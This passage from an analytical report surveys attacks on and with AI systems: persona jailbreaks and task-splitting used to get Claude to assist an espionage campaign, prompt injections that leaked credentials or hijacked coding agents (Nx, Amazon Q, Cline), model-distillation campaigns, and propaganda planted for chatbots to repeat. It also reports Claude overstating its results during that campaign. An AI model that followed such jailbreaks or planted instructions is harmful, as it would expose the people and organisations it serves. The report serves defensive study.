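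The 0.78% covers only what reached XLab's sensors, so the true share may differ. The operator also had few easy MCP targets. A scan in May found more than 21,000 reachable MCP services, but only about 90 advertised a tool for running commands. Where such a tool has no login, the botnet can call it directly, as an agent would. The attack is customised only in the sense that its author had to know how MCP works, and no model is involved.

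### "Traditional supply chain tactics"

In the same May document that describes the OpenClaw skills, Google's analysts say that attackers rely on "traditional supply chain tactics", such as hiding malicious code in popular libraries. LiteLLM is a good example. Ox's results seem to suggest the opposite. Hostile instructions were more common than code that runs when someone installs or imports the software, both among flagged MCP servers (22% versus 16%) and among flagged skills (26% versus 0%).

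Ox's comparison reflects how people install these tools as well as what attackers prefer. Installing a skill usually means copying a folder, so there may be no point when code would run automatically, which would help explain the 0%. A hostile skill can still contain a script for the agent to run later, but Ox's category would miss it. Many MCP servers also install nothing, because they run on the publisher's machines. If Ox's 67% for these servers also applies to the flagged ones, only about 33% of the flagged servers could contain code that runs on the user's computer at installation, and the 16% would be about half of those.

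Google and Ox also count different things. Google's analysts draw partly on break-ins that Mandiant investigated, while Ox counts published components, whether or not anyone used them. A count like Ox's gives a compromised package that exposes 2,500 organisations the same weight as a hostile skill that nobody downloads. Google was writing about early 2026, and Ox's data begin in July. Hostile instructions may have become more common in between, but a single four-month sample can't show whether they did.

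Google's phrase describes how the attack is delivered better than it describes the payload. Attackers have long published dangerous components and waited for people to install them, though the dangerous part can now be an instruction to a model. Ox's research lead, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, argues that attackers have good reason to write such instructions because the agent already has the permissions they need. So far, the large documented thefts from AI software have mostly come from malicious code and stolen keys, though in the Nx, Amazon Q and Cline incidents attackers combined a software compromise with instructions to an AI agent.

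## Jailbreaks and model copying seen by AI providers

For about a month, Amazon's decoys recorded what the operators of one campaign told their AI agents. The companies that run AI models see such instructions all the time, because customers' prompts pass through their servers. They also know which account sent each prompt, when and from which internet address, and how the customer paid. Google and Anthropic have used these records to describe jailbreaks by state-linked groups and attempts by other companies to copy their models.

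### What a provider's records contain

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The company's automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each account did and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK's list of attackers' techniques, which gave 13,873 matches. People used Claude to develop hacking tools, mostly malware, in 69% of the accounts, and to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network in only 6.5%.

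These data come from banned accounts, so they are about AI as a tool. Anthropic can ban a hacker who types prompts into his own account. In an indirect prompt injection, such as a stranger's email that hijacks a company's assistant, the account belongs to the victim, and Anthropic has no reason to ban it. The data will therefore miss nearly all of these attacks, however common they are.

Guru and colleagues also left out accounts with too little detail, and their data can't include hackers Anthropic didn't detect. They rated 33.5% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56.1% in the second, but accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

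A provider links an account to a state or a gang by comparing the account's technical traces with what the user asked for and with events elsewhere. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that a group it calls UNC6418 had used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and login details. Soon afterwards, Google saw the group target all of those accounts with phishing. The match is convincing, but few companies could have made it, since Google sees both the prompts and much of the world's email.

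Identifying the people behind an operation doesn't always show who they work for. In September 2026 Anthropic described a spying operation by Chinese speakers, probably in the city of Changsha. Two were undergraduates, and one member of the group was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. They could have been working for the state, a contractor or themselves.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Providers keep prompts private to protect customers and victims, and a full account of how they caught someone would help others avoid detection. Google usually publishes a sentence or two from a prompt. Guru and colleagues anonymised their data so readers could not identify the people behind the accounts. Anthropic published internet addresses and domain names for some of its September cases, which other security teams can look for in their own records. A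 match would show that an attacker used a particular server, but not what the attacker asked Claude to do.

Providers also have an incomplete view of this activity. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a China-linked group, UNC5673, using software that pools accounts at several AI companies, and Anthropic found a single reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. The number of accounts may therefore not show how many people are involved. When an operation uses models from several companies, each company sees only its own part.

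### A false expert role

Some state-linked groups try to get past a model's safety rules by presenting their requests as legitimate security work. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC2814 had told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert in device software. UNC2814 presented its work as an audit to look for flaws in TP-Link router software and in a file-transfer system. Google's analysts call this persona-driven jailbreaking, "a simple form of prompt injection". In February they had reported that an operator from APT31, a group based in China, claimed to be a security researcher trying out a tool and directed Gemini to analyse possible ways into specific targets in the United States.

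The pretence can work because real security testers ask for the same things, and a model cannot check a user's job. If it refused all such requests, it would be useless to defenders. The method takes no technical skill and is customised only in the broad sense, since much the same story would suit any chatbot. It also fails at times. UNC795, another group based in China, used Gemini several days a week for its hacking, but Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create things Google's policy forbids. Google gives no success rate, so it is unclear how much more these groups got by inventing roles than they could have got by asking plainly.

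Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest account of what attackers can do by lying to a model about their purpose. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and persuaded Claude that it was helping with a defensive test. They also split the operation into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate copies of Claude so that each job looked routine on its own.

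Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Claude overstated its results, so the operators had to check them. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries.

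Claude's training did not stop the operation, which continued long enough to stand out to Anthropic's monitoring before the company shut it down. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the activity and banning accounts. It named none of the targets and published no addresses or files that other investigators could look for, so the public has only the company's word for the break-ins, the link to China and the 80–90% figure.

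Splitting up the work also makes it hard to say what counts as a jailbreak. Google's analysts found malware called HONESTCUE that sends Gemini a request for a short program to download and run a file, and they thought the request was unlikely to look malicious on its own. If each request is acceptable by itself, the attacker has hidden the purpose of the work but has not bypassed any rule the model could have applied.

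### Whether a jailbreak is an attack on AI

As in Operation Snowball, GTG-1002's operators had to get past a model's safety rules before they could use it against somebody else. There is a good case for calling this an attack on AI, since they did it by lying to the model, which would not have worked on a conventional hacking program. The black market suggests that safety rules are a real obstacle for criminals, who struggle to build good models of their own and so need ways round the rules on other people's. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox, a service advertised by its sellers as a custom AI running on its own machines, relied on commercial models, including Gemini.

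The argument against counting this jailbreak as an attack on an AI system is that GTG-1002's lie only got it the use of a tool. If the group had run an equally capable model without safeguards on its own computers, it would have had nothing to jailbreak, and the 30 organisations would have been in the same danger. Claude worked for its user throughout, and the group did not interfere with what it did for anyone else.

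A persona jailbreak is a security failure for a company that sells a model. GTG-1002 reached at least level 4 on the five-level scale, since the safeguards failed and the group gained from it. But the case is hardly relevant to a company that wants to know whether a stranger could turn its own assistant against it, because GTG-1002 used accounts it controlled.

### "Not yet achieved breakthrough capabilities"

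In the same May document, Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that attackers "have not yet achieved breakthrough capabilities" for defeating the central defences of the most advanced models. That seems hard to reconcile with its account of attackers using false expert roles to steer models past their guardrails. In its February document, however, Google said it had seen no direct attacks on advanced models during 2025 by the state-linked and propaganda groups it tracks, but also described APT31's story to Gemini. Google evidently doesn't count a persona jailbreak as a direct attack.

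The judgement probably means only that Google has not seen anyone find a general way to switch off a model's defences. Attackers have little need for one if an invented job title gets them some of what they want. The February document contains another "no breakthrough" judgement that is easy to confuse with this one, about whether AI has transformed what attackers can do to everyone else.

In September, Anthropic reported that criminals had used prompt injection to steal credentials from an AI vendor. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms, planted instructions in a system the vendor used for automated evaluations. The system then output the credentials it held, including the vendor's keys for several model providers. The group used those keys to continue its hacking, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly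 four days with similar methods. It also tried to access an unreleased Claude model, but Anthropic says every attempt failed.

By Anthropic's account, this is a level 4 attack. It is much more relevant to the question than any jailbreak, because the group turned a working AI system against the company that ran it. Anthropic does not name the vendor or say how many of the thirty other companies lost anything. It presumably learned of the theft because the group was using Claude for its hacking, so it might not have noticed a group that used a different model. Anthropic also saw several actors use prompt injection to extract keys from services built on LiteLLM.

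This is consistent with Google's judgement, since the attackers targeted the software around a model and the secrets it held, where Google's analysts had said the weakness was. But the attackers got in with planted instructions, whereas the analysts had emphasised malicious code.

### How to copy a model from its answers

Model extraction does not require a break-in, only an account. The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the one trained on them is the student. Suppose a rival company has collected n prompts x_1, …, x_n and the teacher's answers y_1, …, y_n. The student has internal settings θ, and with these it gives each answer some probability q_θ(y_i | x_i). Training adjusts θ to reduce

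L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log q_θ(y_i | x_i).

This sum falls as the student assigns higher probabilities to the teacher's answers. For example, a single-token answer adds 0.69 to the sum if the student gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 at 0.9. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would, although the rival has never seen the teacher's settings.

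Answers that include the teacher model's reasoning are especially useful because the student model can be trained on the steps as well as the result. Google and Anthropic usually show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, so people who want to copy the model try to extract the full version. A rival can also have the teacher grade the student's work and use the grades in reinforcement learning.

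In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. The range of questions suggested that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's abilities in languages other than English. Google said it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributed extraction attempts to private companies and researchers around the world but did not name any.

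### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic named the companies it suspected, all of them Chinese. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. By September it was accusing seven laboratories, including SenseTime, for which it gave no count. OpenAI had said in January 2025 that DeepSeek may have trained a model on OpenAI's data without permission.

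| Published (2026) | Laboratory | Period counted | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 | about 24,000 for all three February cases |
| February | Moonshot | not given | over 3.4 million | see DeepSeek |
| February | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million | see DeepSeek |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April–5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |
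| September | Alibaba | May–July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| September | Moonshot | May–July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

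The rows can't be added together because the two counts for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, and an exchange can be anything from a long piece of reasoning to one small step in an agent's work. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Some of Moonshot's exchanges came from its own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of these customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented the replies as its own model's work, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

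Even a huge campaign can look ordinary when it is spread over enough accounts. The June figures come to about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could reach. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts. In the February cases, it found shared payment methods and coordinated timing in DeepSeek's traffic. It also found that data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

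This evidence is fairly specific, and Anthropic says that other companies corroborated some of it. But the laboratories often reach Claude through resellers that mix many customers' traffic, and Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts that it had linked to Alibaba. It is therefore easier to be sure that a laboratory ran a campaign than to be sure how many of the exchanges were its own.

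Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, published its article on the June letter. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. Tian called the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and said that companies across the industry use distillation. He is right that they do, as Anthropic also says, but that doesn't address the allegation that Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts for it.

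Anthropic has interests of its own here because it competes with these laboratories. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, Anthropic also used the letter to ask Congress for stricter limits on chip exports and for penalties on distillation. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use.

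### Attack or breach of terms

People describe model copying in very different ways. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) calls model extraction "a type of corporate espionage". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) describes the conduct Anthropic alleged in February as a violation of the company's terms of service. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls distillation without permission both intellectual property theft and a breach of Google's terms.

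The milder description fits a customer who asks ordinary questions and saves the answers, because this exploits no weakness in the model. Google itself sells a distillation service, and its analysts accept that extraction does not usually threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of an AI service, which security teams normally protect. SenseTime's case is even less like an attack on a model, since Anthropic says the company bought some of its transcripts from data vendors.

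A model-copying campaign that uses false identities and stolen payment cards is fraudulent, but a video-streaming service could be defrauded in the same way. Attempts to extract hidden reasoning target the model itself, because they depend on how it responds to instructions. Anthropic describes one laboratory that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Most of the techniques failed, and the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Nasr and colleagues used the same trial-and-error approach against published defences, whereas this laboratory used it against a commercial product.

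Moonshot and DeepSeek went further by bypassing a specific feature that Anthropic uses to keep Claude's reasoning private, which makes their attacks customised in the narrow sense. If Anthropic's account is right, the attacks also reach level 5, because each company succeeded repeatedly. To make such extraction harder, Anthropic has since changed how new accounts can use Claude's reasoning.

It is less clear whether a state was behind any of this. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that Anthropic, in its June letter, accused the Chinese government of complicity. In September, Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the laboratories. The Chinese government may well approve, but a company has a commercial motive to copy a competitor's product even without orders from an intelligence service.

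## State propaganda planted for chatbots to repeat

A government that wants chatbots to favour its account of a war can publish that account where AI systems will read it, without hiding any commands. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. VIGINUM, the French government's disinformation watchdog, exposed the network in 2024 and attributed it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. The EU imposed sanctions on TigerWeb and its founder, Yevgeni Shevchenko, in 2025.

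DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes an automated operation that translates material from Russian state media and Telegram channels into more than 80 languages and posts it on more than 150 sites. In February 2026, twenty of the sites carried a story about a phone call in which President Zelenskyy supposedly told Belgium's prime minister that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found no sign that the call had happened.

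NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and 6.3 million in 2025. In March 2025 NewsGuard said it had confirmed that the network publishes to influence AI models rather than human readers. That statement combines a claim about what chatbots repeat with a separate claim about what the network's owners want.

### Training data and live search

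Data poisoning in the strict sense targets a model's training data. A propagandist can publish many copies of a false claim and can also try to get it into sources that developers value. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors were citing Pravda sites, and many developers train on Wikipedia. Developers can remove known propaganda sites from the training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes for one multilingual model, but that filter would miss the same text on an unlisted site.

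Live search is the quicker route, because the propagandist only needs a page that ranks high when the chatbot looks up a user's question. According to Riddle, the network's sites are heavily optimised for search engines, and links to them in Wikipedia make them look more authoritative. Marc Faddoul, director of the non-profit AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that news articles exposing the network could push its sites up the rankings, because search engines treat links as a sign of importance.

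If an answer cites a Pravda page, or repeats a story that appeared after the model's training ended, the claim probably came from live search. A false answer without a citation is harder to trace. The model may have absorbed the claim in training, taken it from a page it did not cite, or accepted what the user's question implied. Audits that count citations therefore measure live search and reveal little about what the model absorbed in training.

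### Two audits from spring 2025

NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found a rate of 5%. The details of NewsGuard's test in the table come from UNITED24 Media's *Researchers Reveal How Russia’s Propaganda Network “Infects” Leading AI Chatbots* and The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

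| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 prompts, each put to every chatbot eight times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.5% | 5% (21 answers) |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% (56 answers) | 8% (34 answers) |

The two audits are much closer on how often chatbots linked to Pravda than on how often they repeated its claims. NewsGuard's 33.5% is about 151 answers, so at least 95 of the false answers did not link to Pravda. The chatbots may have found some of those claims elsewhere.

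The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap. NewsGuard asks about each claim neutrally, then in a way that assumes it is true, and then as a propagandist who wants help spreading it. A chatbot could write a false article for the propagandist even if Pravda did not exist. Alyukov and colleagues used five of NewsGuard's prompts, along with three about broad claims that reputable media had already debunked and five about details found only in Pravda stories, such as supposed biological laboratories in Armenia.

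The audits also counted repeats differently. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as a repeat only if it confirmed the false claim. They accuse NewsGuard of mixing such answers with ones that flagged the claim as disinformation. The Al Jazeera opinion article *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* says NewsGuard counted answers that urged caution. But NewsGuard put 48.2% of answers in a separate category for debunking and 18.2% in one for inconclusive answers, so the criticism can't apply to every cautious answer. Outsiders can't settle this dispute because NewsGuard did not release its prompts.

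Timing may also matter. NewsGuard says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that it tests claims while they are spreading and that later tests benefit from newer debunking. Alyukov and colleagues ran their tests on 22 April, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report. NewsGuard had asked whether Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, according to an AFP report carried by Nukta. When Alyukov and colleagues asked about the claim, no chatbot linked to Pravda, according to their appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025).

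Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links they found to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Of the 34 links, 20 came from their own narrow prompts, 14 from NewsGuard's and none from the broad ones. Only four of the 34 answers used the link to support a false claim. Nearly all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot, which must have cited Pravda in close to a third of its 104 answers. The average of 8% therefore describes none of the four chatbots well. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but few, if any, of the links.

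The study is small, with 416 answers from only 13 different prompts. Its explanation, data voids, is also compatible with deliberate planting. A data void can explain why a chatbot used a Pravda page, but not why someone published it, and Lawfare treats voids and planting as separate causes that can coexist. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything. But a network that copies everything will fill some voids without targeting them.

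### Figures from 2026

Results from 2026 range from reassuring to alarming, mostly because the testers asked different questions. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that popular chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions, written by NPR and NewsGuard, about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reported that the German broadcaster NDR found chatbots cited Pravda in two of 30 queries.

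NewsGuard tested Anthropic's Claude and found that it repeated pro-Kremlin claims in three of 20 answers to typical users, or 15%, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026, *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*). In seven earlier audits, Claude had cited such media only 4% of the time. In one answer, it cited a Pravda site to confirm, falsely, that the magazine *Le Point* had reported 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers deserting in France. With only 20 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, so the test is weak evidence that Claude had become worse.

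The highest figures come from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026). The study deliberately used subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media ignore. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%.

GDI defines a repeat much more broadly than Alyukov and colleagues did. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. GDI counts this as a repeat, although a careful journalist might have written the same. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of its repeats, or about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral did so in 48% of its repeats, or about 34% of all its answers. These rates apply only to questions that GDI selected because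 good sources were missing.

GDI also tried blocking 191 suspect sites from Claude's searches. Such sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for only one with it. But Claude agreed with the false claim about as often either way (10 and 13 of the 34 answers, too few to show a difference). Blocking may do little if other sites carry the same claim. The Decoder reported a related problem with Copilot, which stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and instead cited the network's posts on the Russian social network VK. Copilot can't have stopped completely, since Alyukov and colleagues still got Pravda links from it in April.

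Other Russian outlets get similar results. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned body set up by the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52% explicitly refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

None of these percentages shows how often ordinary users see such answers. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give users in the EU at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. The researchers multiplied the number of people who use chatbots for news by the share of interest in Ukraine, the number of answers per visit and the share of answers under Russian influence. An error in any of these numbers changes the total proportionally.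 For example, if 5% of answers were under Russian influence instead of 33%, the total would be less than a sixth as large.

### The 250-document experiment

The strongest evidence that outsiders could influence a model through its training data comes from an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes training models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text, with added documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. About 250 such documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If each document had 1,000 tokens, the planted text would be about a millionth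 of the largest dataset.

The Pravda network publishes far more than 250 articles a day, but that volume doesn't mean it can easily change models' answers about the war. Its false claims compete with everything other people have written on the subject, whereas nothing else in the training data shows what should follow a trigger phrase.

A simplified calculation shows the difference. Suppose that a question appears in the training data with a false answer f times and a true answer t times, and that the model gives the false answer probability q. Training on these examples reduces

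L(q) = −[f log q + t log(1 − q)] / (f + t),

which is lowest at q = f / (f + t). For a trigger phrase, t is zero, so q approaches 1 however much unrelated text the model reads. With 250 false answers and 25,000 true ones, q is about 1%. Real training is messier, since people word questions in many ways, developers remove duplicates, and later training also changes the answers.

The calculation suggests that a claim nobody else has written about would be the easiest to plant, since its t is close to zero, as with a trigger phrase. The experiment did not test this. It made a model output gibberish after a fixed phrase, which is different from getting it to assert a false claim in ordinary conversation, however the user words the question.

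*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) also offers evidence that training text affects models' answers about the war. It compared four open models with the same base but different further training, asking them about ten wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The answers depended more on the make-up of the training text, the languages it covered and the format of the prompt than on which country's developers had adapted the model. But those developers chose the text themselves, so the comparison doesn't show that an outsider could have planted it.

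### What the makers appear to want

The American Sunlight Project coined the phrase "LLM grooming" for publishing in bulk to influence language models. Its researchers suspected that Pravda's sites had an automated audience because the sites were so unpleasant for people to use. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they wrote only of a "potential intent", whereas NewsGuard announced that it had "confirmed" the strategy.

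NewsGuard cites a talk in Moscow in January 2025 by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda for Russia. He told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows that a propagandist close to the Russian state had the idea of influencing AI this way, but NewsGuard's summary does not connect him with TigerWeb. Shevchenko and his company do not seem to have named chatbots as a target in any public statement or leaked document.

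The network's behaviour also has more ordinary explanations. DFRLab describes the operation as a way to get sanctioned media past EU restrictions by copying it onto new domains. Shevchenko's career began in web development and search optimisation, according to a biography cited by Centrum.cz, and someone with that background might build a similar network to win search traffic. Alyukov and colleagues add that people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Millions of articles would impress a sponsor even if nobody read them.

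There is much clearer evidence of intent for a different organisation, the Social Design Agency in Moscow, which the US, UK and EU have sanctioned. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg report, describes 73 leaked files from the agency. One plan, for a 200,000-page reference site aimed at Germany, set a goal to "train" six AI platforms a month using edited articles. It had separate goals for search engines, so the planners evidently saw chatbots as a separate target.

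The disinformation scholar Thomas Rid assumes the leak is genuine, according to osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*. Bloomberg used internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the files had existed. VSquare reports that the files also point to officials in Russia's Presidential Administration. This makes the link to the state stronger than in most cases of suspected AI manipulation. But the plan does not name the German sites, and Baker and Bengani report no chatbot that repeated material from them, so the agency's project is at level 2.

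Pravda is at level 3 for delivery because its pages have repeatedly reached deployed chatbots through live search. It counts as an attack on AI only if the network intends to influence chatbots, and researchers have only inferred that intention. The campaign is not clearly customised for AI, even in the broad sense, because the same articles can mislead human readers and fill ordinary search results. Level 4 would require harm to a real user or a gain for the network, but the false answers in the audits went to people who already knew the claims were false. Some ordinary users have probably received similar answers, but only the AI companies have records that would show how many.

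## Cases in which a real attack worked

Four attacks from 2025 and 2026 are often cited as proof that someone has used a prompt against a working AI system and done damage. They involved the build tool Nx, Amazon's coding assistant Q, the coding agent Cline, and a cryptocurrency wallet linked to the chatbot Grok. With Nx and Amazon Q, the attacker had already got in by conventional means and used the prompt afterwards. With Cline and the Grok wallet, the attacker seems to have got in through the prompt.

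### Nx

Nx is a free tool that JavaScript developers use to build and test software. It gets 4.6 million downloads a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). In August 2025 an attacker published versions of Nx that stole from the people who installed them.

Snyk, a security company, traces the attack to a code contribution on 21 August. Three days later, a malicious change made Nx's automated build system send the attacker the token that the developers used to publish on npm. With that token, the attacker could release software under the Nx name. Up to this point the attacker had not accessed anyone else's AI system, although Snyk thinks Claude Code wrote the original contribution.

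Kurmi (2025), of the security company StepSecurity, reports that the first malicious version appeared at about 10:32 pm UTC on 26 August and that the malicious versions stayed online for just over five hours. When a developer installed one, a script searched the computer for access keys, tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for command-line AI assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, which developers run in a text window and often allow to read their files. It prompted any assistant it found to search for sensitive files. The malware then posted the stolen material to public GitHub repositories, where others could take it too.

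Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes this as a development of "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs already on the victim's computer. A file search by a coding assistant may attract less attention than one by an unknown program, because the assistant routinely searches files.

The malware ran on the user's computer and entered its request as the user would have, whereas researchers usually test injections in which the assistant mistakes text in an outside document for a command. Marking outside material as untrusted would therefore not have helped, just as it doesn't help against the prefilled "Summarize with AI" buttons.

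Estimates of the harm vary widely. The Stack, writing on 27 August, reported hundreds of downloads. lf32's *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a personal blog post from October, gives 2,180 compromised GitHub accounts, 7,200 exposed repositories and 2,349 stolen credentials. These totals may include damage from later use of the stolen credentials. lf32 also claims that the 2,180 developers "got hacked by their own AI assistants", but the malware on their computers could steal keys without an assistant. Neither account separates what the assistants found from what the malware found by itself.

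The Nx theft would still have been serious without the prompt, and the theft as a whole is at level 4. The prompt was customised in the narrow sense, since the script looked for three particular products. But the attacker mainly used victims' AI assistants as tools to rob them, and it is unclear how often the assistants followed the prompt.

### Amazon Q

A month before the Nx attack, someone put a much more destructive prompt into the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Visual Studio Code is a popular code editor. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the prompt told the assistant to clean the system by deleting local files and cloud resources, including stored data, running servers and user accounts.

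SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that a person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media they had submitted a change to the extension's public code on 13 July and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". It dates the affected release, version 1.84.0, to 17 July. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), confirms that the attacker used an access token to add malicious code, which then went into a release automatically.

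AWS inspected the code and found that it had changed nothing on customers' systems because a syntax error stopped it from running. AWS has an interest in saying so, but the extension is open source, and outsiders could check the code. The company then released a clean version, 1.85.0. SC Media's figure of more than 964,000 installations covers the whole period since launch, so it doesn't show how many people received the tampered version.

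The attacker's stated motive was protest. BeyondMachines (2025) reports that the attacker wanted to expose Amazon's "AI security theater", and *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) describes the aim as warning users. The syntax error could have been deliberate, because someone who only wanted to give a warning might not want the prompt to run, but it could just as easily have been a careless mistake.

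The token was the dangerous part of this attack, because someone who can change an extension's code can also make it delete files with ordinary commands, which don't depend on a model following instructions. The prompt reached users' computers, but the error kept it from reaching a model. The attack therefore belongs at level 2, or at level 3 if delivering the tampered product is enough.

### Cline

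Cline's developers keep its code on GitHub, where anyone can open an "issue" to report a bug. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own account, the developers set up an AI helper on 21 December 2025 to sort these issues. It used Claude and could execute commands on the machine that ran the job. Any GitHub user could therefore write an issue that might lead the model to run a program.

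The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the flaw and worked out how an attacker could get from a bug report to Cline's release system:

1. The attacker opens an issue with instructions to Claude in the title.
2. Claude runs the attacker's code while sorting the issue. In the version that SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* describes, Claude installs a package from the attacker's own copy of the project.
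3. The sorting job has few permissions, so the code can't change Cline directly. But the job shares a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that builds a new test version every night. The code pushes out the genuine files and plants altered ones.
4. The nightly job loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code, this time with access to the tokens that Cline uses to publish software.

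Only the first two steps depend on AI. The others exploit the shared cache and the way Cline handled its tokens. SafeDep notes that the tokens for the nightly test versions could also be used to publish the normal product.

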